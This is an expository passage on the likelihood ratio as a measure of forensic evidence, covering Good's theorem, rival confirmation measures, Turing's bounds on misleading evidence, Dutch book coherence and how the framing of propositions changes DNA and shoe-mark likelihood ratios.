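Huber (2008), in *Milne's Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure*, identified where Milne and Good disagree. The logarithm of the LR meets four of Milne's five conditions, as the philosopher Branden Fitelson had already observed. It fails the fifth, which says that if two hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, the evidence supports them equally. Milne's conditions compare the probability of the evidence under a hypothesis with its overall probability. Huber rewrote them to compare it with the probability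 of the evidence if the hypothesis is false. Milne's proof, with small changes, then yields the log of the LR.

Milne's fifth condition seems hard to deny. Suppose the defendant has a lodger with a shoe of the same make, size and wear, so that the findings have a probability of 0.8 whichever shoe made the mark. A juror gives a probability of 0.5 to the defendant's shoe, 0.1 to the lodger's, and 0.4 to some other shoe, in which case the findings have a probability of 0.01. The overall probability of the findings is 0.484, so the probability ratio is 0.8/0.484, or 1.65, for both the defendant's shoe and the lodger's. That seems right, because the mark fits both equally well.

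The LR here differs between the two shoes. For "the defendant's shoe made it" against "it did not", the denominator is an average over the lodger's shoe and the strangers' shoes. The lodger's shoe accounts for a fifth of that alternative, so the average is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.168, and the LR is about 4.8. For "the lodger's shoe made it" against "it did not", the same calculation gives about 1.8. Users of the LR can reply that the values differ because each hypothesis is compared with a different alternative. Comparing the lodger's shoe directly with the defendant's gives an LR of exactly 1, which agrees with the intuition that the mark fits both.

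The example also shows a weakness in Good's first premise. The 0.168 depends on how probable the juror thought the lodger's shoe was compared with the strangers', so y depends on part of the prior. The value of the evidence is free of priors only when each proposition determines the probability of the findings by itself. When a proposition covers several possibilities, someone has to weight them. The statistician Herman Rubin raised this point with Good, who agreed that such a probability is not well defined in non-Bayesian statistics and replied that a Bayesian assumes it has a definite value. Even when weights are needed, the value of the evidence does not depend on the prior odds of H1 against H2.

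Crupi, Chater and Tentori (2013), in *New Axioms for Probability and Likelihood Ratio Measures*, reduced the dispute to a single axiom. They start from two axioms that both camps can accept. The first is that support depends only on the probabilities of the hypothesis, the evidence and their combinations. The second is that one finding supports a hypothesis more than another does if it would leave the hypothesis more probable. Adding a version of Milne's fifth condition leaves only the measures that increase with the probability ratio, while adding a condition called modularity instead leaves only those that increase with the LR.

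Modularity applies to evidence that is independent given each proposition, like the shoe mark and the account of the neighbour who saw someone climb the fence. It requires that the mark support H1 by the same amount whether or not the juror has already heard the neighbour. For the juror who starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, the mark's probability ratio is 74 if the mark comes first. If the neighbour testifies first, and that account has an LR of 10, the juror is at 1 to 100 before hearing about the mark, and the mark's probability ratio is 45. The difference measure is 0.07 in the first order and 0.43 in the second, while the LR is 80 in both. For a court this is a better argument than Good's first premise, because it requires only that the value of the mark not depend on the order of the witnesses, without assuming from the start that priors are irrelevant.

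Good's earlier proofs and Milne's assume that the measure varies continuously. Fitelson objected that this assumption has no intuitive connection with what a measure of support ought to do. It also excludes cases as simple as drawing balls from an urn, where only a limited number of probabilities occur. Huber thinks the assumption is reasonable, because a measure should work for every possible assignment of probabilities, and there is a continuum of those however few balls there are. Crupi and colleagues answered the objection with proofs that don't need the assumption, and Good's 1989 proof needs only the spinner.

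Some philosophers do not single out one measure. James Joyce holds that the probability ratio measures a change in the total evidence for a hypothesis, while the LR measures a change in the net evidence for it over its denial. Huber is sympathetic, and suggests reading all these derivations as descriptions of what each measure takes into account, which leaves open what anyone should take into account. Steel's *Bayesian Confirmation Theory and the Likelihood Principle* also allows more than one measure, within limits. This pluralism does little to weaken the case for the LR in forensic work, because an expert needs a number that does not require prior odds for the propositions, and both the difference measure and the probability ratio require them.

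### Why the logarithm

Good's theorem allows any increasing function of the LR. If weights must also add, as they do in a scale pan, the function has to be the logarithm. The weight of two findings together is then the weight of the first plus the weight of the second given the first.

LRs multiply, so if weights of evidence are to add, weight must be an increasing function h of the LR with h(uv) = h(u) + h(v). Setting v = 1 shows that h(1) = 0, so evidence that favours neither side has zero weight. Setting v = u gives h(u²) = 2h(u), and repeating this gives h(uⁿ) = n h(u) for any whole number n. The same rule then holds for fractional powers and, because h is increasing, for all real powers. So h(u) must be c log u, where the constant c sets the unit. Decibans use c = 10 and logarithms to base ten.

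Additivity cannot settle the dispute between measures because, as Good pointed out, the difference measure and the log of the probability ratio are also additive. Additivity is a reason to put the LR on a log scale only once the LR has been chosen on other grounds.

The log scale does have some practical meaning. Going from an LR of 10 to 20 and going from 1,000 to 2,000 both double the odds, and both add about 3 decibans, but on the LR scale the second step is a hundred times as large as the first. A scale on which equal steps stand for equal amounts, like degrees Celsius, is called an interval scale. Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, argues that the log of the LR is the only good candidate for an interval-scale measure of confirmation.

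### The law of likelihood

Some statisticians refuse to give a probability to a proposition such as "the defendant's shoe made the mark", which either happened or did not, so they cannot argue from prior and posterior odds. Many of them still use the LR, relying on a principle that the philosopher Ian Hacking named the law of likelihood in 1965 and that the statisticians A. W. F. Edwards and Richard Royall later defended. Under this law, findings favour H1 over H2 if they are more probable under H1 than under H2, and the LR measures how strongly. Good remarked that the probability of guilt or innocence does not appear in his simplest proof, so it too can sometimes be taken as non-Bayesian.

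The best-known objection is that the law always favours a hypothesis made to fit the data. Royall discussed a version with playing cards. You draw a card from a shuffled pack, and it is the ace of diamonds. The probability of that card was 1/52 if the pack is ordinary and 1 if it consists of 52 aces of diamonds. Under the law, the draw therefore favours the trick pack by a factor of 52, and any other card would have favoured some equally silly hypothesis. Likewise, a defence lawyer could suggest that the mark came from an unknown shoe that was certain to leave exactly this impression, and the mark would favour that shoe over the defendant's by 1 to 0.8.

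Royall replies that the factor of 52 is correct but is not a reason to believe in the trick pack. The LR measures how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and it is never enough on its own to settle what to believe. A Bayesian can show this with numbers. Suppose that before the draw you gave a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the pack being a trick pack, spread evenly over the 52 cards it might repeat. The draw multiplies the odds of the ace-of-diamonds pack against the ordinary pack by 52, and it eliminates the other 51 trick packs. The odds that you are holding a trick pack are therefore still 1 to 999. The evidence favours the ace-of-diamonds hypothesis because that hypothesis was chosen to fit the card drawn, and its prior is small because it was one of 52 that shared the original 1 in 1,000.

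This defence works, but likelihoodists who refuse to use priors cannot give its second half. They can say only that belief is a separate matter. This limits them less in a trial than it would in a laboratory, because in a trial someone else has the job of deciding what to believe.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld raised a related objection against Good, using two coins rigged so that they land differently 90 percent of the time, both heads 5 percent and both tails 5 percent. Seeing that the first coin shows heads raises the probability of "both coins are heads" from 5 to 10 percent, an LR of about 2.1. It lowers the probability of "the second coin is heads" from 50 to 10 percent, an LR of 1/9. Once you know the first coin shows heads, the two propositions are equivalent, so the evidence seems to count both for and against one belief. Good replied that they were not equivalent beforehand.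 The LR measures the change in odds, and the first proposition rose from 1 to 19 while the second fell from 1 to 1, both ending at 1 to 9.

Likelihoodism's supposed attraction is its objectivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes likelihoodists as restricting themselves to cases where the likelihoods are completely objective. *QUOL Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* objects that people sometimes disagree about likelihoods and sometimes agree about priors, because historical data can supply a prior. Jurors could dispute the likelihoods for the shoe mark. One may think that every shoe sold in the country is a possible source, and another that only shoes worn by young men in the neighbourhood are, and the two groups of shoes could easily give different values of y.

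### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Another argument for the ratio avoids both priors and any notion of strength of evidence. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson asked how to make the fewest mistakes when deciding between two hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory wants a rule for saying "identification", and will accept wrongly identifying at most 10 percent of the shoes that did not make the mark. Within that limit it wants to identify as many as possible of the shoes that did. For a smudged mark, the comparison can come out in four ways:

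| Result | Probability under H1 | Probability under H2 | LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern, size, wear and damage agree | 0.24 | 0.02 | 12 |
| Pattern, size and wear agree | 0.35 | 0.08 | 4.4 |
| Only pattern and size agree | 0.38 | 0.10 | 3.8 |
| Pattern or size differs | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

Counting a result as an identification adds its probability under H2 to the rate of false identifications, which is limited to 10 percent, and its probability under H1 to the rate of true ones. The laboratory should therefore choose the results with the highest ratio of the second probability to the first, which is the LR. The two results with the highest LRs together reach the limit exactly and identify 59 percent of the true sources. A laboratory that ranked results by the difference between the two probabilities would start with the third, since 0.38 − 0.10 is the largest gap. That result alone would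 reach the limit and identify only 38 percent.

The lemma generalizes this. For a given rate of false identifications, no rule identifies more true sources than one that accepts results from the highest LR down until it reaches that rate. If always accepting the next result would exceed the rate, the rule accepts it only some of the time, at random. The proof is the shopping argument. Any rule that includes a result with a lower LR and leaves out one with a higher LR can swap some of the first for some of the second, and so gain true identifications without adding false ones.

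Neyman and Pearson were not interested in weighing evidence for a juror, which makes their agreement with Good more impressive, but the agreement is limited. The lemma applies when each hypothesis fixes the probability of every result, and it determines only how the results rank. An LR of 12 ranks above one of 4.4, but the square or the logarithm of the LR would give the same ranking. The rule also discards information. Someone told only that the laboratory made an identification has findings with an LR of 0.59/0.10, or 5.9, when the actual result had an LR of 12 or of 4.4.

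### Whose probabilities

By Good's theorem, if a person accepts the two premises, the value they put on the evidence can depend only on the ratio of two of their own probabilities. If the values must also add, the measure is the logarithm of that ratio. The theorem does not determine the two probabilities themselves. Two jurors could both follow it even if one thought that one shoe in two would agree with the mark and the other thought that one in 10,000 would.

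Good's 1991 chapter assumes a trial before a single judge without a jury, to avoid the complication of handling several people's probabilities, though Good thought that a worthwhile topic. Both x and y are that judge's probabilities for the evidence presented in court. Defenders of reporting LRs have cited the theorem in support of the expert's testimony. Lund and Iyer agree that each person should use an LR to update their own odds, but object that the theorem does not cover an LR calculated by someone else.

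## How likelihood ratios combine and what coherence guarantees

Few cases depend on a single finding. Besides the shoe mark, the burglar might leave a fibre on the window latch or carry away glass on a sleeve, and the fact-finder has to combine these findings. The rules for combining them follow from the basic rules of probability, provided that all the probabilities are held by one person and are consistent with each other.

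Swapping the propositions inverts the likelihood ratio (LR). If the findings are 80 times as probable under H1 as under H2, they are 1/80 as probable under H2 as under H1. If a defence lawyer asks how strongly the mark supports the proposition that another shoe made it, the answer is 1/80. A juror ends up with the same probabilities whichever ratio they use.

### Several findings at once

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Applying this under each proposition and dividing gives the chain rule:

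$$LR(E_1 \text{ and } E_2) = \frac{P(E_1 \mid H_1)}{P(E_1 \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, H_1)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, H_2)} = LR(E_1) \times LR(E_2 \text{ given } E_1)$$

The last factor is the LR of the new finding for someone who already knows the old one.

Until now the examiner has treated agreement in pattern, size and wear as one finding. Suppose instead that the LR of 80 comes from the sole pattern alone, and that the examiner then finds that the mark is the same size as the defendant's shoe. One shoe in ten is this size. If the size is certain under H1, the size match has an LR of 1/0.1, or 10, by itself, and multiplying the two LRs gives 800.

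But suppose the maker sold this sole in only a few sizes, so that half of the shoes with the pattern are the size in the mark. Another shoe with the pattern then has a 50 percent chance of matching the size too. The size given the pattern therefore has an LR of 1/0.5, or 2, and the joint LR is 160. The juror who began at odds of 1 to 1,000 would reach a probability of 14 percent with an LR of 160, compared with 44 percent with an LR of 800.

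The examiner could have started with the size, which has an LR of 10. One shoe in 200 has both features, so 5 percent of shoes of this size have the pattern, and the pattern given the size has an LR of 0.8/0.05, or 16. The joint LR is again 160. The order of the evidence doesn't change the joint LR, but it changes how much each finding seems to add, since the pattern has an LR of 80 if it comes first and 16 if it comes second. Good suggested checking one's judgment by imagining that the evidence had arrived in another order and seeing whether the judgment changed.

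LRs can be multiplied without conditioning one finding on another when the findings are independent under H1 and also under H2. Witness evidence often fails this condition. Fenton and Neil (2021), in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*, consider a partial DNA profile with an LR of 100 and an eyewitness who would place the defendant at the scene with probability 0.5 if the DNA is the defendant's and 0.1 if it is not. An identification has an LR of 5, so the joint LR is 500. If the witness has already heard about the DNA match, the probabilities might rise to 0.9 and 0.3, which reduces the LR of the identification to 3 and the joint LR to 300. However, a failure to identify the defendant is stronger evidence against H1 when the witness knew about the match. It would reduce the joint LR from 100 to about 14, compared with about 56 if the witness had not known.

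Findings can also be dependent when a proposition covers several possibilities. In the earlier example, the defendant's lodger owns a shoe just like the defendant's and accounts for a fifth of H2, which brought the LR of the mark down to about 4.8. Suppose the mark also contains floor wax from the house the two of them share, with a probability of 0.8 if either of their shoes made the mark and 0.01 if a stranger's did. The wax alone also has an LR of about 4.8. The joint LR is only about 5, not the 23 or so that multiplying would give. Once the juror knows how well the mark agrees, the lodger accounts for 95 percent of the probability of H2, and the lodger's shoe explains the wax as well as the defendant's does, so the wax adds a factor of only 1.05. More findings that are equally probable with either shoe cannot raise the LR above 5, because the lodger accounted for a fifth of H2 at the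 start.

Sometimes a finding bears on the proposition only through other uncertain matters, such as whether the police collected the DNA sample properly. The chain rule still holds, but the probabilities in it are hard to work out by hand. Fenton and Neil draw such a case as a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which matters influence others, and use software to calculate the posterior probability. Dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds gives the LR. In their example, the LR is 94.79 whether the prior probability is 1 in 1,001 or one half.

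### How often the evidence misleads

Suppose H2 is true, and go back to the original shoe mark. There is a 1 percent chance that the defendant's shoe will agree with the mark by coincidence, and the examiner will then report an LR of 80. Otherwise the shoe disagrees, which has a probability of 0.2 under H1 and 0.99 under H2, for an LR of about 0.2. The average LR is

$$0.01 \times 80 + 0.99 \times \frac{0.2}{0.99} = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1$$

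The average is 1 for any kind of evidence. Write E₁, E₂ and so on for the possible results. To find the average LR when H2 is true, weight the LR of each result by its probability under H2:

$$\sum_i P(E_i \mid H_2) \times \frac{P(E_i \mid H_1)}{P(E_i \mid H_2)} = \sum_i P(E_i \mid H_1) = 1$$

The probabilities under H2 cancel, leaving the total probability of all results under H1. If some result is possible only under H1, the sum omits it and the average is below 1. Good credited this to Turing, who found it in 1940 or 1941, and noted that the statistician Abraham Wald discovered it independently. In Good's loaded-die example, the average LR for loading when the die is fair is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1.

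The LR for a false proposition averages 1, but evidence still tends to count against it. When H2 is true in the shoe example, most results have an LR of 0.2, and a few coincidences with an LR of 80 bring the average up to 1. The weight of evidence gives a better picture, since one LR of 80 cannot outweigh so many small ones on a log scale. The average weight is about −6.7 decibans when H2 is true and about +14 when H1 is true. Turing showed that the average weight in favour of the truth is never negative, so looking at more evidence helps on average, if gathering it takes no time or money.

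The chance of getting an LR of k or more when H2 is true is at most 1/k. Each such result is at least k times as probable under H1 as under H2, so their total probability under H1 is at least k times their total under H2. The total under H1 cannot exceed 1, so the total under H2 cannot exceed 1/k. For an LR of 80 the limit is 1.25 percent, and the shoe example comes close to it at 1 percent. Forensic DNA specialists call this Turing's rule, as in *Are low LRs reliable?* (2020), but Good says in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* that G. C. Wall first drew his attention to it in 1949.

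For an LR of 80, the 1/k limit means that a shoe that did not make the mark has at most a 1.25 percent chance of reaching that LR. Reading it as at most a 1.25 percent chance that another shoe made the mark would be the prosecutor's fallacy again. The limit also applies to one comparison at a time. If the police compare the mark with 10,000 shoes that did not make it, as many as 125 could be expected to reach an LR of 80.

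An examiner cannot, however, get around the limit by continuing to look for features until the LR is high enough. Turing proposed a similar method for codebreaking, adding up the weights as evidence came in and accepting a hypothesis when the total passed a threshold. The proof above still works if each "result" is defined as everything the examiner saw before stopping, but the examiner has to count the features that disagreed as well as those that agreed.

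Good also describes Turing's calculation of how widely weights of evidence scatter. If the weight in favour of a true hypothesis follows a normal curve, its average determines its spread. For an average of 16 decibans (an LR of 40), the standard deviation is about 12. The weight will be below 4 decibans (an LR of only 2.5) about one time in six, and above 28 (an LR of about 630) equally often. About once in 740 times, the evidence will favour the false hypothesis by a factor of more than 100. Good remarked that the large spread was disturbing for radar operators. It should also make a court cautious about reading much into one modest LR.

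### The likelihood ratio of a likelihood ratio

If an examiner forgets the details of a comparison and remembers only that the LR was 80, they lose nothing that matters to the choice between the propositions. For example, suppose only two sets of findings give an LR of 80, one with probabilities of 0.4 under H1 and 0.005 under H2, and the other with probabilities of 0.24 and 0.003. The chance of getting an LR of 80 is then 0.64 under H1 and 0.008 under H2, and the ratio of these is also 80.

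This works for any value r. Each result with an LR of r is r times as probable under H1 as under H2, so their total is too:

$$P(LR = r \mid H_1) = r \times P(LR = r \mid H_2)$$

So for a coherent assessor the value r is itself a finding with an LR of r. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, put it as "the LR of the LR is the LR". Good's list includes the same result for weights of evidence. The result means that how often each LR will occur when H2 is true determines how often it will occur when H1 is true. Averaging both sides of the equation over all values of r gives Turing's average of 1 again.

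It also makes the examiner's LR sufficient for updating the examiner's own odds, but a juror who hears that LR has different probabilities. The equation can also hold for the examiner's probabilities without holding for how often each LR actually occurs. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer point out that a speaker-recognition system satisfies the equation automatically if one statistical model supplies both the LR and the probabilities of getting that LR. A system can fail the real test, which is to check how often it gives each LR for recordings whose speakers are known.

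### Avoiding a sure loss

All of these results assume that a person's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. The best-known argument that they should be coherent comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926 and the statistician Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s, and it is based on betting. If you think a statement has a probability of 0.3, you should regard 30 cents as a fair price to buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true.

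The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who assigns a probability of 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its denial. A bookmaker sells them a bet on each, paying $1 if it wins, for a total of $1.02. Exactly one bet must win, so they get back $1 and lose 2 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

The same thing can happen to a juror who mishandles the size of the shoe. This juror accepts that one shoe in 100 has the pattern and that half of those are the right size, but multiplies 0.01 by 0.1 anyway and concludes that one shoe in 1,000 has both features. Someone is about to draw a shoe at random, and a bookmaker offers three bets at the juror's own prices:

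- The juror pays $5 for a bet that returns $500 if the shoe has the pattern.
- The juror pays $500 for a bet that returns $1,000 if the shoe is the right size. If it lacks the pattern, the bet is off and the juror gets the $500 back.
- The juror receives $1 for promising to pay $1,000 if the shoe has both features.

| The shoe has | Pattern bet | Size bet | Promise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
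| No such pattern | −$5 | $0 | +$1 | −$4 |
| The pattern, wrong size | +$495 | −$500 | +$1 | −$4 |
| Both features | +$495 | +$500 | −$999 | −$4 |

De Finetti and others proved that anyone whose prices break the rules of probability is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved the converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book against prices that obey the rules. The argument needs both theorems, because a guaranteed loss is a reason to obey the rules only if obeying them avoids it. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek gives the example of death, which is no reason to obey the rules because people who obey them die too.

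The obvious objection is that the juror can refuse to bet. Few people meet a bookmaker who knows their degrees of belief and wants to exploit them, and Hájek compares the threat of a sure loss to the possibility of a painful death in Venice, which is little reason to avoid the city. A careless bookmaker might also take the other side of all three bets and hand the juror a sure $4. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Czech book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hájek's answer to this second problem, which is to assume that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent person can then also make a sure gain when somebody offers a bargain, so the possibility of sure gains no longer favours incoherence. Only incoherent people are open to sure losses.

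Prices are also not always a good guide to beliefs. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might take either of two $2 bets but not both, so the value of a set of bets need not be the sum of their separate values. Stating the stakes in units of value instead of dollars avoids this, but the usual way of defining such units already assumes preferences consistent enough to imply the rules of probability. And even if incoherence did cost money, that might show only that it was imprudent. The philosopher David Christensen imagined a Bayesian Thought Police that tortured anyone who broke these rules, which would give people a good reason to obey without showing that anything was wrong with their beliefs.

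Ramsey's defenders answer that the money only illustrates an inconsistency. In the table, the juror's first two bets amount to a $5 ticket that pays $1,000 if the shoe has both features, because if the shoe has the pattern, the first bet pays the $500 that the second costs. In the third bet, the juror sells the same ticket for $1. The juror has set two prices for it, which is a mistake even if nobody ever bets.

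This seems right for the juror, whose error is obvious without a bookmaker, because half of one in 100 is one in 200. It is less convincing as a rule for all beliefs. Coherence requires certainty about every logical truth, so a person who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem was proved, and is only fairly confident that it is true, is incoherent but not unreasonable. For human beings, then, coherence is better seen as an ideal than as a test of rationality.

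The odds form of Bayes' rule relates probabilities that a juror holds at one moment, including the probability of H1 on the supposition that the shoe agrees with the mark. A trial also requires the juror to adopt that probability after hearing that the shoe agrees. David Lewis devised a betting argument for this requirement, in which the bookmaker places some bets before the evidence arrives and others after it. Hájek notes that fewer philosophers accept this argument. Christensen objected that a bookmaker can also make a sure profit by betting with both a husband and wife who disagree, and nobody would call either of them irrational for that reason.

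### Coherent and wrong

Avoiding a sure loss ensures only that a person's opinions are consistent with one another. The statistician Joseph Kadane, whom Lund and Iyer quote, wrote that "the most extraordinary nonsense can be expressed coherently", and gave the example that the moon is made of green cheese.

Suppose a second juror doesn't know that the maker sold the sole in only a few sizes, and assumes that one in ten shoes with the pattern are the right size, as with shoes in general. This juror also puts the share with both features at one in 1,000, and gets an LR of 800. Unlike the first juror's probabilities, this juror's are consistent, so no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against this juror. When H2 is true, the juror's own probabilities imply that an LR of 800 turns up at most once in 800 comparisons and that the average LR is 1. With real shoes, it would turn up once in 200 comparisons,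 and the average would be about 4.2. The juror could discover the mistake through a trial on shoes of known origin, but not by reflecting on their own opinions.

Software can produce the same kind of error. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) warns that a program for identifying authors may rank evidence correctly by strength while the size of its LRs means little, because its model simplifies how people write.

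Even people who share all the data can be coherent and disagree. Lund and Iyer imagine a machine that tosses a coin eight times and gets five heads followed by three tails. Three people then give the probability of heads on the next toss:

- The first is certain that the machine is fair and says 0.5.
- The second thought beforehand that every possible bias was equally likely, and says 0.6.
- The third suspects that each toss depends on the one before. Both of the tosses that followed a tail were tails, and the last toss was a tail, so this person says 0.325.

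All three applied Bayes' rule correctly, and Lund and Iyer conclude that none of them can be called incorrect. That is fair after eight tosses, but with more tosses it would soon stop being fair. The first person gave no probability to the machine being biased, so they could never learn that it was, and they could still say 0.5 after a thousand heads in a row without violating coherence.

An examiner who knows about the sizes and a juror who does not are like Christensen's married couple. A bookmaker could buy the ticket that pays $1,000 for both features from the juror for $1, sell it to the examiner for $5, and be sure of a $4 profit. Neither has made a logical error. They disagree about how many of the shoes with that pattern are that size, and finding out would settle it.

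## How the choice of propositions changes the answer

An examiner with good data on shoes can say how often another shoe would agree with the mark, but the data do not show which other shoes to consider. The findings have a likelihood ratio (LR) of 80 if the alternative source of the mark is a stranger's shoe, but an LR of 1 if it is the shoe of the defendant's lodger, who owns an identical pair. The LR changes even though the mark and the defendant's shoe do not. A court therefore cannot tell what an LR means without knowing which two propositions it compares.

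### Whose DNA it is and how it got there

Forensic scientists sort propositions into levels, called the hierarchy of propositions. Source-level propositions concern where some material came from, such as "the bloodstain came from the defendant". Activity-level propositions concern what someone did, such as "the defendant punched the victim", and offence-level propositions concern whether someone committed a crime. When a sample is too small to tell whether it is blood, saliva or skin, scientists drop to the sub-source level and ask only whose DNA it is.

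Jackson and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented burglary. Two masked men break into a couple's bedroom, and one ties the woman's wrists with a pair of tights she had worn to a crowded pub that evening. Police arrest a suspect, and a laboratory finds his DNA profile on the tights. If one unrelated person in a billion shares the profile, the LR is a billion for the proposition that the DNA is his against the proposition that it came from an unknown, unrelated person.

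The suspect then says he was in the same pub, and that his hand brushed the legs of a woman in tights as he passed her on the stairs. The woman confirms that a man touched her legs there, though she cannot say who. If the suspect was that man, the DNA may well be his whether or not he took part in the burglary. The competing propositions are now that he tied her wrists and that some other intruder did. Jackson and colleagues say the LR for such a pair could be dramatically smaller. They give no figure, but we can use invented probabilities to illustrate how far it might fall.

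Suppose that someone who ties a knot with bare hands, as the intruder did, leaves detectable DNA on the stretched part of the fabric with probability 0.6, and that brushing past someone on the stairs leaves it there with probability 0.25. The scientist finds the suspect's DNA on that part and no unknown man's. If the suspect both brushed past the woman and tied her wrists, the findings have probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.7, because his DNA would be missing only if neither contact left any. If he only brushed past her, the findings require that the brush left his DNA and the real intruder left none, which has probability 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. The LR is therefore 0.7 / 0.1 = 7.

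That calculation takes it for granted that the suspect was the man on the stairs. Anyone less sure of his story gets a larger LR:

| Probability that the suspect was the man on the stairs | LR that he tied her wrists |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7 |
| 50% | 13 |
| 1% | about 600 |
| 0% | 1 billion |

The LR returns to a billion only if the suspect's story is impossible, because then, if another intruder tied the knot, only a coincidence between two people's profiles could explain the findings. The jury decides whether to believe the suspect, but the scientist needs some answer to that question before calculating an activity-level LR. Prosecutors may call the story an invention. Jackson and colleagues reply that the scientist has no basis for dismissing it, and suggest reporting LRs at both levels. Biedermann, Champod and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of Forensic DNA Traces When Propositions of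 Interest Relate to Activities*, warn that people who hear only the source-level number are likely to apply it to the question of who did the activity. This risk has grown as laboratories have learned to profile traces too small to see, which pass easily from hand to hand.

Moving up a level can also strengthen the evidence. In another of Jackson and colleagues' examples, an attacker stamps on someone's head outside a nightclub. Blood on a suspect's shoe matches the victim's partial DNA profile, with an LR of 1,000, and the sole matches the marks on the victim's face, with an LR of 50. If the two findings are independent, their combined LR is 50,000. The pattern of the bloodstains helps to show whether the shoe did the stamping, though not whose blood it is. If a scientist gives that pattern a probability of 0.75 if this shoe did the stamping and 0.002 if another shoe did, the pattern adds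 an LR of 375, which brings the total to nearly 19 million. If the suspect then says that he tripped over the victim and kicked the head once by accident, the scientist has to recalculate with that as H2. The victim's blood on the shoe is now unsurprising under either proposition, so the LR may be far smaller.

The same evidence can favour the prosecution at one level and the defence at another. Fenton and Neil describe a simplified version of a real rape case in which the accuser's underwear carried a tiny trace of DNA matching the defendant's. Both sides agreed that the two had been together that day. The laboratory could read so little of the profile that one person in 100 would match, so the match has an LR of 100 for the proposition that the DNA was the defendant's. For the proposition that the defendant committed rape, the match alone has an LR of only 4.8 in their model, because the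 DNA could have got there innocently. Fenton and Neil then assume that, if the DNA was the defendant's, the probability of so small a trace was 0.1 after a rape and 0.8 otherwise. Including the size of the trace lowers the LR for rape to 0.6, which slightly favours the defence.

Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues (2022) write in *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* that scientists rarely have anything to add at offence level, because DNA cannot show consent or intent. The size of a trace bears on what contact took place, which is an activity-level question.

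### Who frames the propositions, and when

In the 1990s a team at the Forensic Science Service, then the main crime laboratory in England and Wales, developed a procedure called Case Assessment and Interpretation. The scientist first learns the circumstances of the case and works out what is in dispute. They then set out a pair of propositions and estimate how probable each possible result would be under each of them. The scientist makes these estimates before agreeing with the client, usually the police, on which tests to run. They then carry out the tests, work out the LR of the actual result, and explain it.

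The scientist words the propositions, but they are meant to represent what the prosecution and the defence each maintain. Hicks and colleagues recommend that the scientist discuss them with both sides before starting work, and redo the evaluation if either side rejects them. Suppose a stolen car hits some pedestrians and the police arrest two men, Smith and Jones, who each admit being in the car but say the other was driving. The useful propositions are that Smith drove and Jones was the passenger, and that Jones drove and Smith was the passenger. An LR comparing Smith with an unknown person as the source of DNA on the driver's airbag would not address the dispute, which is over which of the two men drove.

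Defendants are entitled to say nothing, however, and someone else then has to guess the alternative proposition. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, a survey of software for interpreting DNA, describes two views on who should choose it. One is that a scientist working for the defence should. The other is that the prosecution's scientist can choose an alternative that fits the best available defence and comes close to covering every possibility. Biedermann, Champod and colleagues acknowledge that scientists may learn what the parties allege only at the trial, if at all. By then the report may contain an LR based on a defence the defendant is not putting forward.

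Settling the propositions before the tests makes it harder to adjust the story to fit the results. Suppose a burglar broke a window and the scientist finds no glass on the suspect's clothes. The scientist might conclude that the suspect stood well back. A scientist who had already decided that a window-breaker would probably have glass on his clothes, and that an uninvolved person probably would not, would have to count the absence of glass in the suspect's favour. Scientists can still revise a probability, for instance if the glass turns out to be a rare type, but they have to do it openly and apply the revision to both propositions.

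### The relevant population

If H2 is that another shoe made the mark, the LR depends on which other shoes the examiner counts as the relevant population. The juror who began with a thousand other shoes expected ten of them to agree with the mark. Suppose the juror accepts the neighbour's firm statement that the burglar was a young man. Young men wear 200 of the thousand shoes, and because the sole is fashionable among them, eight of the ten that agree are theirs. The relevant population is now those 200 shoes, of which 4 percent would agree, so the LR falls from 0.8/0.01 = 80 to 0.8/0.04 = 20.

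The defendant is also a young man, so the prior odds have risen from 1:1,000 to 1:200. The posterior odds are now 20:200, or 0.1, compared with 0.08 before, so the case against him has not become weaker. The juror can get the wrong answer if the examiner has a different population in mind. If the examiner reports 80, from a survey of all shoes, and the juror multiplies it by 1:200, the result is 0.4, four times too high.

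The population should depend on what people know about the burglar, not the defendant. If nobody had seen the burglar, the defendant's youth would be no reason to count only young men's shoes, since an old man could have made the mark.

Lund and Iyer asked how sensitive an LR is to the definition of the relevant population. Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) reply in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”* that H2 determines the population, which is why they and others have written so much about how to formulate propositions, ideally in discussion with the prosecution and defence. This is good advice for an examiner preparing a report, but it helps little if the two sides cannot agree, or if a juror, who is not part of that discussion, has a different alternative in mind.

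### The suspect's brother

DNA experts commonly take H2 to be that the DNA came from an unknown person unrelated to the defendant. This leaves out close relatives, who are the people most likely to share the defendant's profile. Suppose the probability of a match is 1 in 1,000,000 for an unrelated man and 1 in 200 for a brother. The LR is then 1,000,000 if the alternative source is an unrelated man, but only 200 if it is the brother.

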